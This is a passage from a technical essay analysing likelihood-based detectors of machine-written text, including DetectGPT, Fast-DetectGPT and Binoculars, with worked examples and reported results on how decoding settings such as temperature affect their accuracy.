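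The paper then works out the curvature term for one family of models, constant-volume flows, which convert an image into random noise by reversible steps that stretch space by the same factor everywhere. With a bell-shaped noise distribution, the relevant second derivatives are negative whatever the model's weights, so the collection with less variance should get the higher likelihood. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The paper describes this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. The analysis also predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixels towards the middle value, will raise its likelihood, and an experiment confirmed this.

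The image paper calls its own approximation crude. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) adds that the approximation relies on strong assumptions and doesn't cover models whose noise distribution has several peaks. Still, the image analysis shows the slope term and gives a reason for dropping it that readers can judge. In the DetectGPT derivation, the assumption of symmetric noise removes the slope term, and the paper doesn't test whether T5's edits are symmetric. The two methods also use curvature differently, since the image analysis compares how two collections are spread around one point, whereas DetectGPT is meant to compare the curvature at one passage with that at another.

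### When the average drop must be zero

A more general argument needs neither a continuous space nor small steps. Let K(y|x) be the probability that the rewriter turns passage x into passage y. Suppose that rewriting leaves the source model's distribution unchanged, so that a large collection of the model's samples has the same distribution after every passage has gone through the rewriter:

Σₓ p(x)K(y|x) = p(y)

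The average log-likelihood of the rewrites is then

Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ K(y|x) log p(y) = Σᵧ p(y) log p(y)

which is also the average log-likelihood of the originals. So the discrepancy, averaged over the model's own samples, is exactly zero (provided these averages are finite). The proof makes no mention of the shape of log p, which could have peaks as sharp as anyone likes.

Statisticians know a general form of this result. *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) states that if a random editing process leaves a distribution unchanged, the average change in any function is zero, as long as the averages exist. Choosing log p as the function gives the argument above. The paper uses the result to reduce noise in certain training calculations. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) calls the underlying construction a Markov chain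 Stein operator.

One such editing process, similar to mask-filling, picks a position at random and redraws the token there from the source model's exact probabilities given all the tokens before and after it. *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models* (2022) uses the same idea to check whether generated data match a target distribution. T5 does something similar, but it uses its own probabilities instead of the source model's.

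The kettle sentence illustrates the argument. It has four possible endings: "boil" (probability 0.4), "whistle" (0.3), "steam" (0.2) and "sing" (0.1). Only the last word changes, so the sum doesn't have to account for any later words.

| How the original ending was chosen | How the replacement is chosen | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the model's probabilities | Drawn from the model's probabilities | 0 |
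| Drawn from the model's probabilities | Each of the four words equally often | 0.23 |
| Drawn from the model's probabilities | Always "boil" | −0.36 |
| Always "boil" | Drawn from the model's probabilities | 0.36 |

All four rows use the same log-likelihood function. They differ only in the writer and the rewriter, and changing these can make the average positive, zero or negative.

An identity shows where a positive average comes from. If q is the distribution of the rewrites of the model's own samples, then

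average discrepancy = [entropy of q − entropy of p] + KL(q‖p)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from p and is zero only if they are equal. In the second row of the table, choosing evenly adds 0.11 of entropy and 0.12 of divergence, which add up to the 0.23. A rewriter that spreads its choices more widely than the source model raises the average, while one that repeatedly chooses the most likely option can lower it below zero.

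In DetectGPT's main experiments, Mitchell and colleagues drew each token from the model's full, unaltered probabilities, so the positive average discrepancy can't come from sampling that favoured likely tokens. Apart from any effect of the 30-token human opening and changes in length, it must come from the difference between T5 and the source model. If T5 had redrawn words exactly as GPT-2 would have, the discrepancies of GPT-2's passages would have averaged zero.

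*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar argument for detectors. It assumes detailed balance, which means that the model writes x and the rewriter turns it into y exactly as often as the model writes y and the rewriter turns it into x. This assumption is stricter than leaving the distribution unchanged, and it leads to the stronger conclusion that a drop of any given size is as likely as a rise of that size, so the average drop is again zero.

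Liu tested the symmetry on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B in 19 subject areas, with a small Gemma model as the rewriter. The paper's summary reports that 50% to 51% of the likelihood differences were positive for three of the four models. This is weaker support than it appears, because Liu had first subtracted an average estimated from AI text in other subject areas, to correct for raw differences that can lean systematically to one side. The correction removes the quantity that the invariance argument is about. Liu also says that no real rewriter meets the condition exactly, which is to be expected when a Gemma model rewrites GPT-4o's text.

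Machine text can still be detected when its average is zero. In the bell-curve example with the edits pulled to the centre, machine passages average 0 and human passages with variance 2 average −0.375. Liu's method relies on this kind of difference. It treats AI text as symmetric and looks for human text that departs from that symmetry.

### Sampled text is usually not at a peak

Mitchell and colleagues give "near local maxima" as an example of where generated text lies, and later papers treat the example as an explanation. *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024) takes the hypothesis to be that language models implicitly choose samples to maximise the log-probability of successive tokens. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* says that a text scores high because it lies near a local optimum of the likelihood.

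Sampling from a distribution does not maximise likelihood. If the most likely token had a 60% chance at every step, the chance that a 200-token passage contained only such tokens would be less than one in 10⁴⁴. Nearly every sampled passage therefore contains many less likely tokens, and replacing one of them with the most likely token at that position will often raise the passage's likelihood, unless it makes the following words less probable.

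*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) explains that samples from a random process instead tend to fall in its typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprise per symbol is within a small margin of the process's entropy per symbol. As the sequences get longer, this set holds nearly all the probability, yet it often leaves out the most probable sequence. The paper's example is again the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In a hundred tosses, all heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads.

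The coin example also shows that a drop in likelihood can occur away from any peak. In a sequence of 100 tosses with 60 heads, turning a head into a tail lowers the log-likelihood by 0.405, and turning a tail into a head raises it by the same amount. The sequence isn't a local maximum, because 40 of its 100 neighbours are more probable, but the neighbours' log-likelihood is still 0.08 lower on average. Rethrowing a randomly chosen toss instead of turning it over gives an average drop of zero, as the invariance argument requires.

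The theorem that Meister and colleagues cite assumes that the process behaves the same way at every position, which is doubtful for a language model over the course of an essay. Mudireddy and colleagues prove their version without that assumption, by comparing a text's average surprise with the entropies along that same text. They also argue that, in a finite text, a gap of more than three standard deviations, as they define them, should occur at most one time in nine.

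The most probable outputs of language models are often useless. Meister and colleagues cite a translation experiment in which the most probable output was usually an empty string. In *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) searched for the most probable responses of LLaMA-based models to 1,000 prompts and found that some were empty. Yoshida argues that such outputs may not come from model error. Even a perfect model of human text can have a strange most probable output, just as an accurate model of a coin biased toward heads gives all heads the highest probability of any sequence. These results concern the global maximum of likelihood, and a passage could still lie at a local maximum.

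How far samples fall from the peaks depends on the decoding settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B under 37 settings, using the prompts for 2,000 human texts. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift them towards the likeliest tokens. Perplexity averaged 2.6 at temperature 0.5, 11.1 at 0.9 and 38.1 at 1, compared with 14.3 for the human texts, so at temperature 1 the model's samples were less predictable on average than human writing. A few very odd texts can distort these averages (limiting the choice to the 50 likeliest tokens gave a higher perplexity than limiting it to 75), but the difference between 2.6 and 38.1 is too large to dismiss. The idea that a model writes near its peaks fits low temperatures much better than the unaltered sampling in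 DetectGPT's main experiments.

None of this rules out negative curvature at the sampled passages. In a smooth space, integration by parts gives

E[−tr(H)] = E[|g|²]

where both averages are over the model's own samples and the density fades to zero at the edges. The right-hand side can't be negative, so a model's samples do lie in regions of negative curvature on average, even if they are far from any peak. On the bell curve, both sides equal 1. To that extent the curvature hypothesis is sound, but the identity doesn't imply that the curvature is weaker at human passages.

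### The best evidence for curvature

Mitchell and colleagues' strongest evidence is that detection improves with larger mask-filling models and works poorly with random replacements. They argue that a larger T5 represents the space of meanings better, so its random steps are more meaningful and it estimates the curvature more accurately.

The finding is well supported, but the other explanation also predicts it. In the bell-curve example, extra noise in the rewriter raises the discrepancy of human and machine passages by the same amount and makes individual values vary more. A better rewriter should therefore separate the two groups more clearly, as the larger T5 models did.

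*Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains a related family of detectors entirely by directed movement. These detectors ask a language model to rewrite a passage and measure how far the rewrite is from the original. The paper represents texts as points in space and assumes that rewriting moves a text to the nearest point the model could have written, plus a small random error. Machine text is already in the model's region, so it moves only by the error. Human text may start outside the region and, if so, has further to move. The paper proves from these assumptions that human text moves at least as far as machine text on average.

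Such movement belongs to the slope term in the Taylor expansion. A human passage that moves towards the model's region tends to gain likelihood, which lowers its discrepancy, while a machine passage does not gain in this way. This account has two weaknesses. It assumes that machine text is the projection of human text onto the model's region, which Zhou and colleagues call their key hypothesis, and it has the suspected model do the rewriting, whereas DetectGPT uses T5. But it needs no second derivatives. The distance that Zhou and colleagues eventually train is the absolute difference in log-likelihood per token between a text and its rewrite, which is closely related to the perturbation discrepancy.

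Redrawing the masked words from the source model's own exact probabilities would be a better test than enlarging T5. This is feasible for a small open model and single-word gaps, because the probability of each candidate word is proportional to the likelihood of the whole passage with that word in place. The average discrepancy of the model's own samples would then be provably zero, and the experiment would show whether human passages fall below zero and by how much.

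## How can the measure be computed without rewriting the text?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. DetectGPT uses only the probability of the token that actually occurs. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, uses all of these probabilities to compare each token with the alternatives at that position, so it needs no rewrites. Its score, called conditional probability curvature, is the number of standard deviations by which the text's log-likelihood exceeds the value expected if each token were drawn from the model's probabilities at that position.

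### Keeping the context fixed

DetectGPT has to run the scoring model again for every rewrite, because a replaced word changes the context of all the tokens after it.

In Fast-DetectGPT, an alternative never becomes part of the context. Take "The kettle began to boil". At the second position, the program draws an alternative to "kettle" from the model's probabilities after "The", and might get "dog". At the third, it returns to the original text and draws an alternative to "began" after "The kettle", not after "The dog". The draws are therefore independent of one another. A sequence of alternatives x̃ has the score

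log p(x̃ | x) = Σⱼ log p(x̃ⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the context always comes from the original passage x. If every alternative happens to match the original token, this is the ordinary log-likelihood.

One run of the model is enough because, when the whole text is already there, the network calculates the lists for all positions together. With 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that run yields ten million probabilities, which cover every alternative the program could draw. Bao and colleagues draw 10,000 alternatives at each position by default, which takes one line of code. The score is then

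d(x) = (log p(x) − μ̃) / σ̃

where μ̃ and σ̃ are the mean and standard deviation of log p(x̃ | x) over the draws.

### The exact version, at one position and at many

The program doesn't actually need to draw anything. Since the draws are independent, their means and variances add up across positions, and it can calculate both directly from the lists:

μⱼ = Σᵥ p(v) log p(v), and μ̃ = Σⱼ μⱼ

σⱼ² = Σᵥ p(v) (log p(v))² − μⱼ², and σ̃² = Σⱼ σⱼ²

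Here v runs over the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of v at position j after the original tokens. Bao and colleagues found that this version was almost exactly as accurate as using 10,000 draws and about 10% faster. It needs the full list of probabilities at each position, which companies seldom provide for their proprietary models, though *Glimpse* offers a way around this.

Suppose only three tokens are possible at a position, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean log-probability is −1.030 and the standard deviation is 0.365.

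| Token's probability | Log-probability | Difference from the mean | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | +0.337 | +0.92 |
| 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.174 | −0.48 |
| 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.580 | −1.59 |

Min-K%++, a test for whether a text was in a model's training data, uses token scores like those in the last column. Fast-DetectGPT instead adds up the differences in the third column and divides the total once, by its standard deviation. If a writer chose the most likely token at 17 of 25 such positions, the second most likely at 6 and the third at 2, the differences would add up to 3.52, the standard deviation would be √25 × 0.365 = 1.82, and the score would be 1.93. If the counts were 12, 8 and 5, which is close to the proportions in the list, the score would be −0.14.

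One improbable token can outweigh many probable ones. If the model gives a word a 99% chance and the writer uses the only alternative, that word's log-probability is 4.55 below the mean. Offsetting this would take 14 of the likeliest tokens in the table above, so a typo or an unexpected name can considerably lower the score of a short text.

Weighted by their probabilities, the three token scores average zero: 0.5 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.48 − 0.2 × 1.59 = 0. The same holds for any list of token probabilities. If a model samples text from its unaltered probabilities and then scores that text, the numerator of d(x) therefore averages zero, so something else must explain the values of around 3 that Bao and colleagues describe as typical of machine text.

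### Likelihood plus entropy

When a single model supplies both the alternatives and the scores, −μⱼ is the entropy Hⱼ of the list at position j. The numerator is then the sum of two much older measures:

log p(x) − μ̃ = log p(x) + Σⱼ Hⱼ

Dividing this by the number of tokens gives the average entropy minus the average surprise. Mudireddy and colleagues showed that this difference shrinks towards zero as a model's own text gets longer.

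Bao and colleagues say they did not expect such a simple combination to work so well. On text from five open models, likelihood alone had an average AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50. Their sum, divided by the standard deviation, reached 0.99. Where many continuations are possible, entropy is high and the token is likely to be surprising whoever chose it, so adding the two measures removes much of the variation unrelated to authorship. In ChatGPT's news articles, adding the entropy at each position reduced the standard deviation of the token log-likelihoods from 2.19 to 1.63, a 44% cut in variance.

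Dividing by σ̃ raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC by only 0.002, compared with 0.017 for the equivalent step in DetectGPT. It mainly makes scores from different models and datasets easier to compare. Scores for texts of different lengths are still not directly comparable, because the numerator grows in proportion to the length, while σ̃ grows only with its square root. A passage four times as long as the 25-token example, with the same mix of choices, would score 3.86 instead of 1.93.

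The alternatives can also come from a second model, the sampling model q, while the scoring model p still supplies the log-probabilities. The mean at each position becomes Σᵥ q(v) log p(v). Its negative is the cross-entropy of the two models, which is the average surprise, under p, of tokens drawn from q. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) writes the numerator as the passage's length times the difference between the average cross-entropy and the average surprise. The two models must share a vocabulary because the formula multiplies q(v) by log p(v) for each token v.

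With two models, the scoring model's own samples no longer have to average zero. If q gave the three tokens in the example equal probability, text drawn from p would exceed the new mean by 0.14 per token. When Bao and colleagues had three source models score their own text, using GPT-J as the sampling model raised the average AUROC from 0.993 to 0.995, but the smaller GPT-2 lowered it to 0.974. For text from unknown models, they paired GPT-J with GPT-Neo as the scoring model. According to *SPADE* (2026), their code repository now recommends Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version instead.

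### What the shortcut gives up

Fast-DetectGPT never scores a reworded passage. Its independent draws for the kettle sentence might be "A", "dog", "was", "its" and "whistle". Each draw is scored given the original words before it, so log p(x̃ | x) is not the log-likelihood of "A dog was its whistle". DetectGPT's derivation compares the log-likelihood at a point with its values at nearby points. Fast-DetectGPT has no nearby points, so it doesn't estimate a Hessian trace, even under DetectGPT's generous assumptions. The word "curvature" is an analogy, and Bao and colleagues leave the theory to future work.

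Their informal explanation is also hard to accept as it stands. They write that the conditional probability function reaches its maximum at a machine-generated passage. But the function is a product with a separate factor for each position, so its maximum is the sequence with the likeliest token at every position, and a sampled passage is almost never that sequence. *SPADE* adds to the confusion by placing AI text at "a local maximum of that curvature", although the curvature here is the score itself.

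*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) interprets both DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT as approximate likelihood ratios. Each method compares a text's probability under the suspected model with a reference value estimated from sampled text. This interpretation does not require the idea of a likelihood surface or peak.

With this shortcut, the effect of a rare word no longer cancels out. It did in the earlier samovar example because every variant contained the word. Fast-DetectGPT instead compares "samovar" with the other words that could follow "The". If "samovar" is a hundredth as probable as "kettle", the numerator is 4.6 lower than it would be with "kettle". The method corrects for how hard each position is to predict, but a writer's choice of an unusual subject still counts as evidence of human authorship. Later mentions of the samovar should lower the numerator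 less, since the model has already seen the word.

Fast-DetectGPT also ignores how a word choice affects the words after it. If a passage contains "New York", replacing only "New" with "Los" would make "York" very improbable. Rescoring the full text would capture this effect, but Fast-DetectGPT compares "New" and "Los" using only the preceding words. In principle this loses information, though the results suggest that having an exact baseline at every position helps more than the lost information would.

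### The original results

Bao and colleagues used the same five open models and three kinds of English writing as Mitchell and colleagues. When each source model scored its own text, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.9887, against 0.9554 for DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues call this a relative improvement of about 75%, because the gain is about three quarters of the difference between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect 1. Most of the gain came where DetectGPT had been weak. On Wikipedia paragraphs generated by GPT-NeoX, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.96, while on news generated by GPT-Neo it fell from 0.991 to 0.989.

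The researchers had to use surrogate models for ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each chat model to write as a professional journalist, novelist or technical writer, at a temperature of 0.8, and collected 150 texts of each kind. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.9338 on these texts, and DetectGPT averaged 0.7225.

| Test | Five open models, scoring their own text | ChatGPT, scored by GPT-Neo | GPT-4, scored by GPT-Neo |
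|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

DetectGPT is a weak baseline in the last two columns because plain log-likelihood beat it by a wide margin. The improvement over log-likelihood was only about 0.03 on ChatGPT's text, but 0.08 on GPT-4's.

On stories by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of the machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. With 150 human stories, 1% is one or two texts, so the actual false positive rate could easily be a few times higher. On text from the older GPT-3, Fast-DetectGPT with local surrogates averaged 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 that DetectGPT achieved with GPT-3's own probabilities, but on biomedical answers it scored 0.72 to DetectGPT's 0.84.

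The difference in speed was much larger. Scoring the news texts for all five open models on an A100 graphics processor took DetectGPT 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours) and Fast-DetectGPT 233 seconds, a factor of about 340, not counting the time to load the models. DetectGPT used 100 rewrites per passage in this comparison. With ten, as in the Stanford student project, it would have been less accurate, but the factor would have been closer to 34.

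These figures date from 2023 and concern models that have long been superseded, but the method is still a standard component of newer detectors.

### Related scores

Other detectors combine the same ingredients differently. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) divides the observed surprise by the expected surprise, whereas Fast-DetectGPT subtracts one from the other. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces two scores that use the rank of each token. *DNA-GPT* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the suspected model to write new endings for the passage. *Training-Free LLM-Generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of how the token probabilities fluctuate, and calls the full version Lastde++.

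In the table, ℓⱼ is the log-probability of the actual token at position j and rⱼ is its rank. As above, μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives.

| Score | Formula | Extra text needed | Machine text tends to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Σ(ℓⱼ − μⱼ) / √Σσⱼ² | None | High |
| Binoculars | Σℓⱼ / Σμⱼ | None | Low |
| DetectLLM's LRR | −Σℓⱼ / Σ log rⱼ | None | High |
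| DetectLLM's NPR | Average log-rank of the rewrites / log-rank of the original | Rewrites by T5 | High |
| DNA-GPT's WScore | Log-likelihood of the real ending − average log-likelihood of the new endings | New endings | High |
| Lastde++ | (Lastde − its mean over sampled tokens) / its standard deviation | None | High |

Binoculars is the closest relative. Let S be a passage's average surprise and C the average cross-entropy of the two models. The Binoculars score is B = S/C, and Fast-DetectGPT's numerator is C − S per token. It follows that

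1 − B = (C − S) / C

If both methods use the same two models in the same roles, B is below 1 exactly when Fast-DetectGPT's score is above zero. The two methods differ only in the divisor. B is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't automatically grow with text length. This makes a fixed threshold more reasonable, and Hans and colleagues use 0.901. *MOSAIC* (2024) also notes the resemblance, but its formula for Fast-DetectGPT has the sign reversed, so machine text scores low.

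The roles of the models are easy to mix up. Hans and colleagues call the models the "observer" and the "performer", and in their introduction the observer measures the passage's surprise. In their default set-up, however, Falcon-7B-Instruct measures it, and the plain Falcon-7B supplies the probabilities for weighting the alternatives. *CrisisFake* (2026) describes an implementation in which the performer measures the surprise. In that implementation, C also covers special tokens that S leaves out, so the identity above holds only approximately.

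Hans and colleagues illustrate the need for a baseline with a passage that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the combination is so odd that the text's surprise, measured with Falcon, was higher than that of the average human text in their data. Its Binoculars score was still only 0.73, because the expected level of surprise was also high throughout.

DetectLLM's log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR) uses ranks as its baseline, dividing the tokens' total surprise by the sum of their log-ranks. A token of rank 1 adds its surprise to the numerator but nothing to the denominator, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a text made up entirely of top choices has no defined score. In the three-token example, a text whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 has an LRR of 2.59/0.69 = 3.7, and one with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 has an LRR of 4.42/2.89 = 1.5. The normalised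 perturbed log-rank (NPR) is DetectGPT with log-ranks in place of log-likelihoods and a ratio in place of a difference. Su and colleagues found NPR more accurate than DetectGPT by 0.01 to 0.02 on average, and on two of their three datasets it needed about ten rewrites to match DetectGPT with a hundred. In Bao and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4, though, both LRR and NPR did worse than plain log-likelihood.

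DNA-GPT cuts a passage in two, gives the first part to the suspected model and has it generate several new endings. WScore compares the log probability of the original ending with those of the new ones. If the model wrote the original under the same settings, all the endings are draws from the same distribution and WScore averages zero. Human endings should be less probable and score below zero. A second version, BScore, needs no probabilities. It counts the sequences of 4 to 25 words that the original ending shares with each new one, giving more weight to longer matches, and a detector can show users these matches as evidence. Generating the endings is slow, and the method depends on the model producing similar endings each time. Dubois and colleagues got poor results from DNA-GPT unless the decoding settings kept the model close to its most likely tokens.

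Lastde++ uses the order of the log-probabilities as well as their size, because Xu and colleagues observed that they fluctuate more abruptly in human text. It slides a four-token window along the sequence, compares each window with the next, and measures the spread of the similarities as an entropy. It then repeats this after smoothing the sequence over two tokens, then three, and so on up to fifteen. The Lastde score is the average log-likelihood divided by the standard deviation of the fifteen entropies. Lastde++ standardises this score as Fast-DetectGPT does, but the exact shortcut doesn't work because the score isn't a sum over positions. It instead draws 100 alternative sequences, all from a single run of the model.

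The same standardisation works for other statistics. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it only to the least probable tokens in each passage, reasoning that humans and models share much routine phrasing. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) instead learns from data how to transform the log-probabilities before combining them. Most of these methods still add or average the token scores without accounting for neighbouring tokens. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent tokens tend to have similar log-likelihoods and log-ranks, and that these values fluctuate most at the start of a text. They use both patterns to smooth the token scores before the detector combines them.

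## When does the signal weaken or reverse?

Fast-DetectGPT's signal is strong when the generating program favours likely tokens and weakens as the program samples more freely. The signal can reverse when the program favours unlikely tokens, so that machine text scores as more human than human text does.

### A score of 3 where theory predicts 0

Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. But if a model samples from its unaltered probabilities and then scores its own text, the numerator of the score averages zero. *AdaDetectGPT* adds that in long passages, the scores of such text follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so only about one passage in 740 would score above 3.

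This follows from the martingale central limit theorem. The ordinary central limit theorem applies to sums of many independent random amounts, which approximately follow a bell curve. It doesn't cover text, because each token depends on the tokens before it. A martingale is a player's running total in a fair game, where the player may change stakes after seeing earlier results but can never expect to gain or lose.

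Scoring a sampled text works like such a game. The winnings at each position are the token's log-probability minus the mean for its list, ℓⱼ − μⱼ. The earlier tokens determine the list, and so how much is at stake, but the expected winnings are zero whatever those tokens are. The total therefore averages zero too, and its variance is the sum of the variances at each position. The theorem implies that the total, divided by √Σσⱼ², approaches the standard bell curve as the passage grows, provided that no single position dominates the total and the accumulated variance is fairly predictable.

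*AdaDetectGPT* checks these conditions on real models. For news, the ratio of accumulated variance to its expected value averaged 1.09 at 100 tokens and 0.99 at 350, and varied less in longer texts. The paper also reports 12 tests of whether the scores follow a bell curve, using three datasets and two models. Only one gave a p-value clearly below 0.1 (0.026), and one such result in 12 tests could easily happen by chance.

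### How decoding settings move the score

Suppose a passage has 200 positions, each with the three tokens from the earlier example, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a program alters these probabilities by sampling only from the top two tokens, it picks them with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The average gain per position is 0.625 × 0.337 − 0.375 × 0.174 = 0.145, which adds up to 29.0 over the passage. Dividing by √200 × 0.365 = 5.16 gives a score of 5.6.

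| How the program picks each token | Chance of picking each token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 1, 0, 0 | +13.1 |
| Sampling from the top two | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | +5.6 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | +4.6 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.17 | +1.3 |
| Unaltered sampling | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | −2.7 |

The rows use the same scoring model and differ only in the rule for picking tokens. For small changes in temperature T, the average score is approximately (1/T − 1) × σ × √L, where σ is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities at one position and L is the number of tokens. Real lists contain thousands of candidates and often have a wider spread than this one. With σ = 1, a temperature of 0.8 would give a 200-token text a score of about 3.5, so a modest change in temperature is enough to produce the scores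 that Bao and colleagues describe.

The theorem doesn't apply to human writing, so the human average near 0 needs a separate explanation. One comes from how models are trained. Suppose we raise every probability in a list to the power β and rescale them to add up to 1, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/β. The log-probability of the actual token x becomes

β log p(x) − log Σᵥ p(v)^β

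At β = 1, the slope of this expression with respect to β is log p(x) − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v), which is again ℓⱼ − μⱼ. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of human text. If this succeeds, no small change in temperature can raise the average log-probability of that text, so the slope must average zero over that text.

The numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score should average about zero for human text similar to a well-trained model's training data, as it does for the model's own unaltered samples, so the score does little to separate the two. If the human text is less likely than expected under the model, its average is negative and some signal remains.

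Decoding settings are thus the most likely reason for scores near 3, although the original experiments don't settle the matter. Bao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but their paper doesn't give the settings for the main runs on five open models. It does report supplementary runs on the same models, in which each model scored its own text:

| Restriction | Looser setting | AUROC | Stricter setting | AUROC |
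|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 40 | 0.992 | 30 | 0.996 |
| Top-p | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.9997 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.9995 | 0.6 | 0.9996 |

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. In all three rows, the stricter setting made detection easier. The main runs had an AUROC of 0.989, slightly lower than with top-k 40. This small difference would be surprising if the main runs had used unaltered sampling, but it isn't enough to determine which settings they used.

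The same runs help explain why researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy is a sign of machine text. Treating high entropy as the sign gave an AUROC of 0.50 in the main runs, 0.41 at temperature 0.8 and 0.30 at 0.6. At lower temperatures, a model tends to write passages in which the next token is easy to predict, so low entropy becomes the better sign.

### One model at 37 settings

Dubois and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how these settings affect detection. They ran two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on their Llama-3.2-3B texts and the matching human ones, which cover 11 kinds of writing. Both detectors used the same Llama model and its instruction-tuned version, so the tester had access to the source model. The table gives AUROCs for some of the settings.

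| Setting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Top-k 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Top-k 50 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Top-k 1000 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The pattern matches the three-token calculation. Detection is easiest when the program stays close to the most likely tokens, and the signal reverses somewhere between temperatures 0.9 and 1.1. The researchers also generated texts with unaltered sampling, but the published table has no figure for them. Both detectors do much worse with top-k 1000, one of the settings closest to unaltered sampling, than with top-k 50.

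At temperature 1.1, the AUROC of 0.02 means that Binoculars rated the human text as more machine-like in 98% of pairs of human and machine texts. The scores still separate the two groups almost perfectly, so a tester who knew the temperature could reverse the classifications, but testers seldom know it. A detector with the usual threshold would classify nearly all the machine texts as human.

Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to Binoculars, to flag texts that are far too surprising as well as those too predictable. This could catch the reversed cases, but it might also flag unusual human writing, such as the Harper's Magazine article that Mudireddy and colleagues found unusually surprising. A second threshold would do little to help Fast-DetectGPT when text is generated with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With a penalty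 of 1.05, the human and machine scores overlap almost completely.

The worst failures have limited practical importance because the text itself is often bad. Dubois and colleagues describe the output at temperatures of 1.1 and above as nonsensical, and strong repetition penalties often had the same effect. They also measured vocabulary diversity and identified the settings that came closest to human writing. At one of these, top-k 100, the AUROC was 0.84 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.92 for Binoculars. Another setting, which removes only extremely improbable tokens, lowered both to about 0.77. In these results, which are more relevant to readable text, the signal is weaker but still useful for ranking.

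Among several properties of the generated text, the average entropy of the model's predictions correlated most strongly with AUROC across the settings, at −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT. Perplexity had a weaker correlation (−0.46 and −0.61). One standard measure of how far the decoding rule had moved the probabilities from their original values had almost no correlation, which makes sense because the direction of the change matters more than its size. Always choosing the likeliest token is a drastic change that makes detection easier, while a small rise in temperature makes it harder.

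AUROC was also lower when the two detector models disagreed more about the next token. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the detectors treat disagreement as a sign of human writing. The Binoculars formula makes this doubtful, because disagreement raises the expected surprise, and dividing by a larger expected surprise makes a text look more machine-like. More plausibly, strange text increases both the disagreement and the actual surprise, but increases the actual surprise more.

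The researchers tried to make the detectors more robust by replacing the main scoring model's probabilities with their average under all 37 settings. This raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90 at temperature 0.9 and from 0.87 to 0.89 at top-k 50, but lowered it slightly at temperature 1.1, from 0.37 to 0.35. A single average can't represent both a program that picks unlikely tokens less often and one that picks them more often.

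Training on varied examples worked better. A RoBERTa classifier trained on text from all the decoding settings was at least 95% accurate on each, but its average accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source. Zero-shot tests are supposed to avoid this weakness with unfamiliar human writing.

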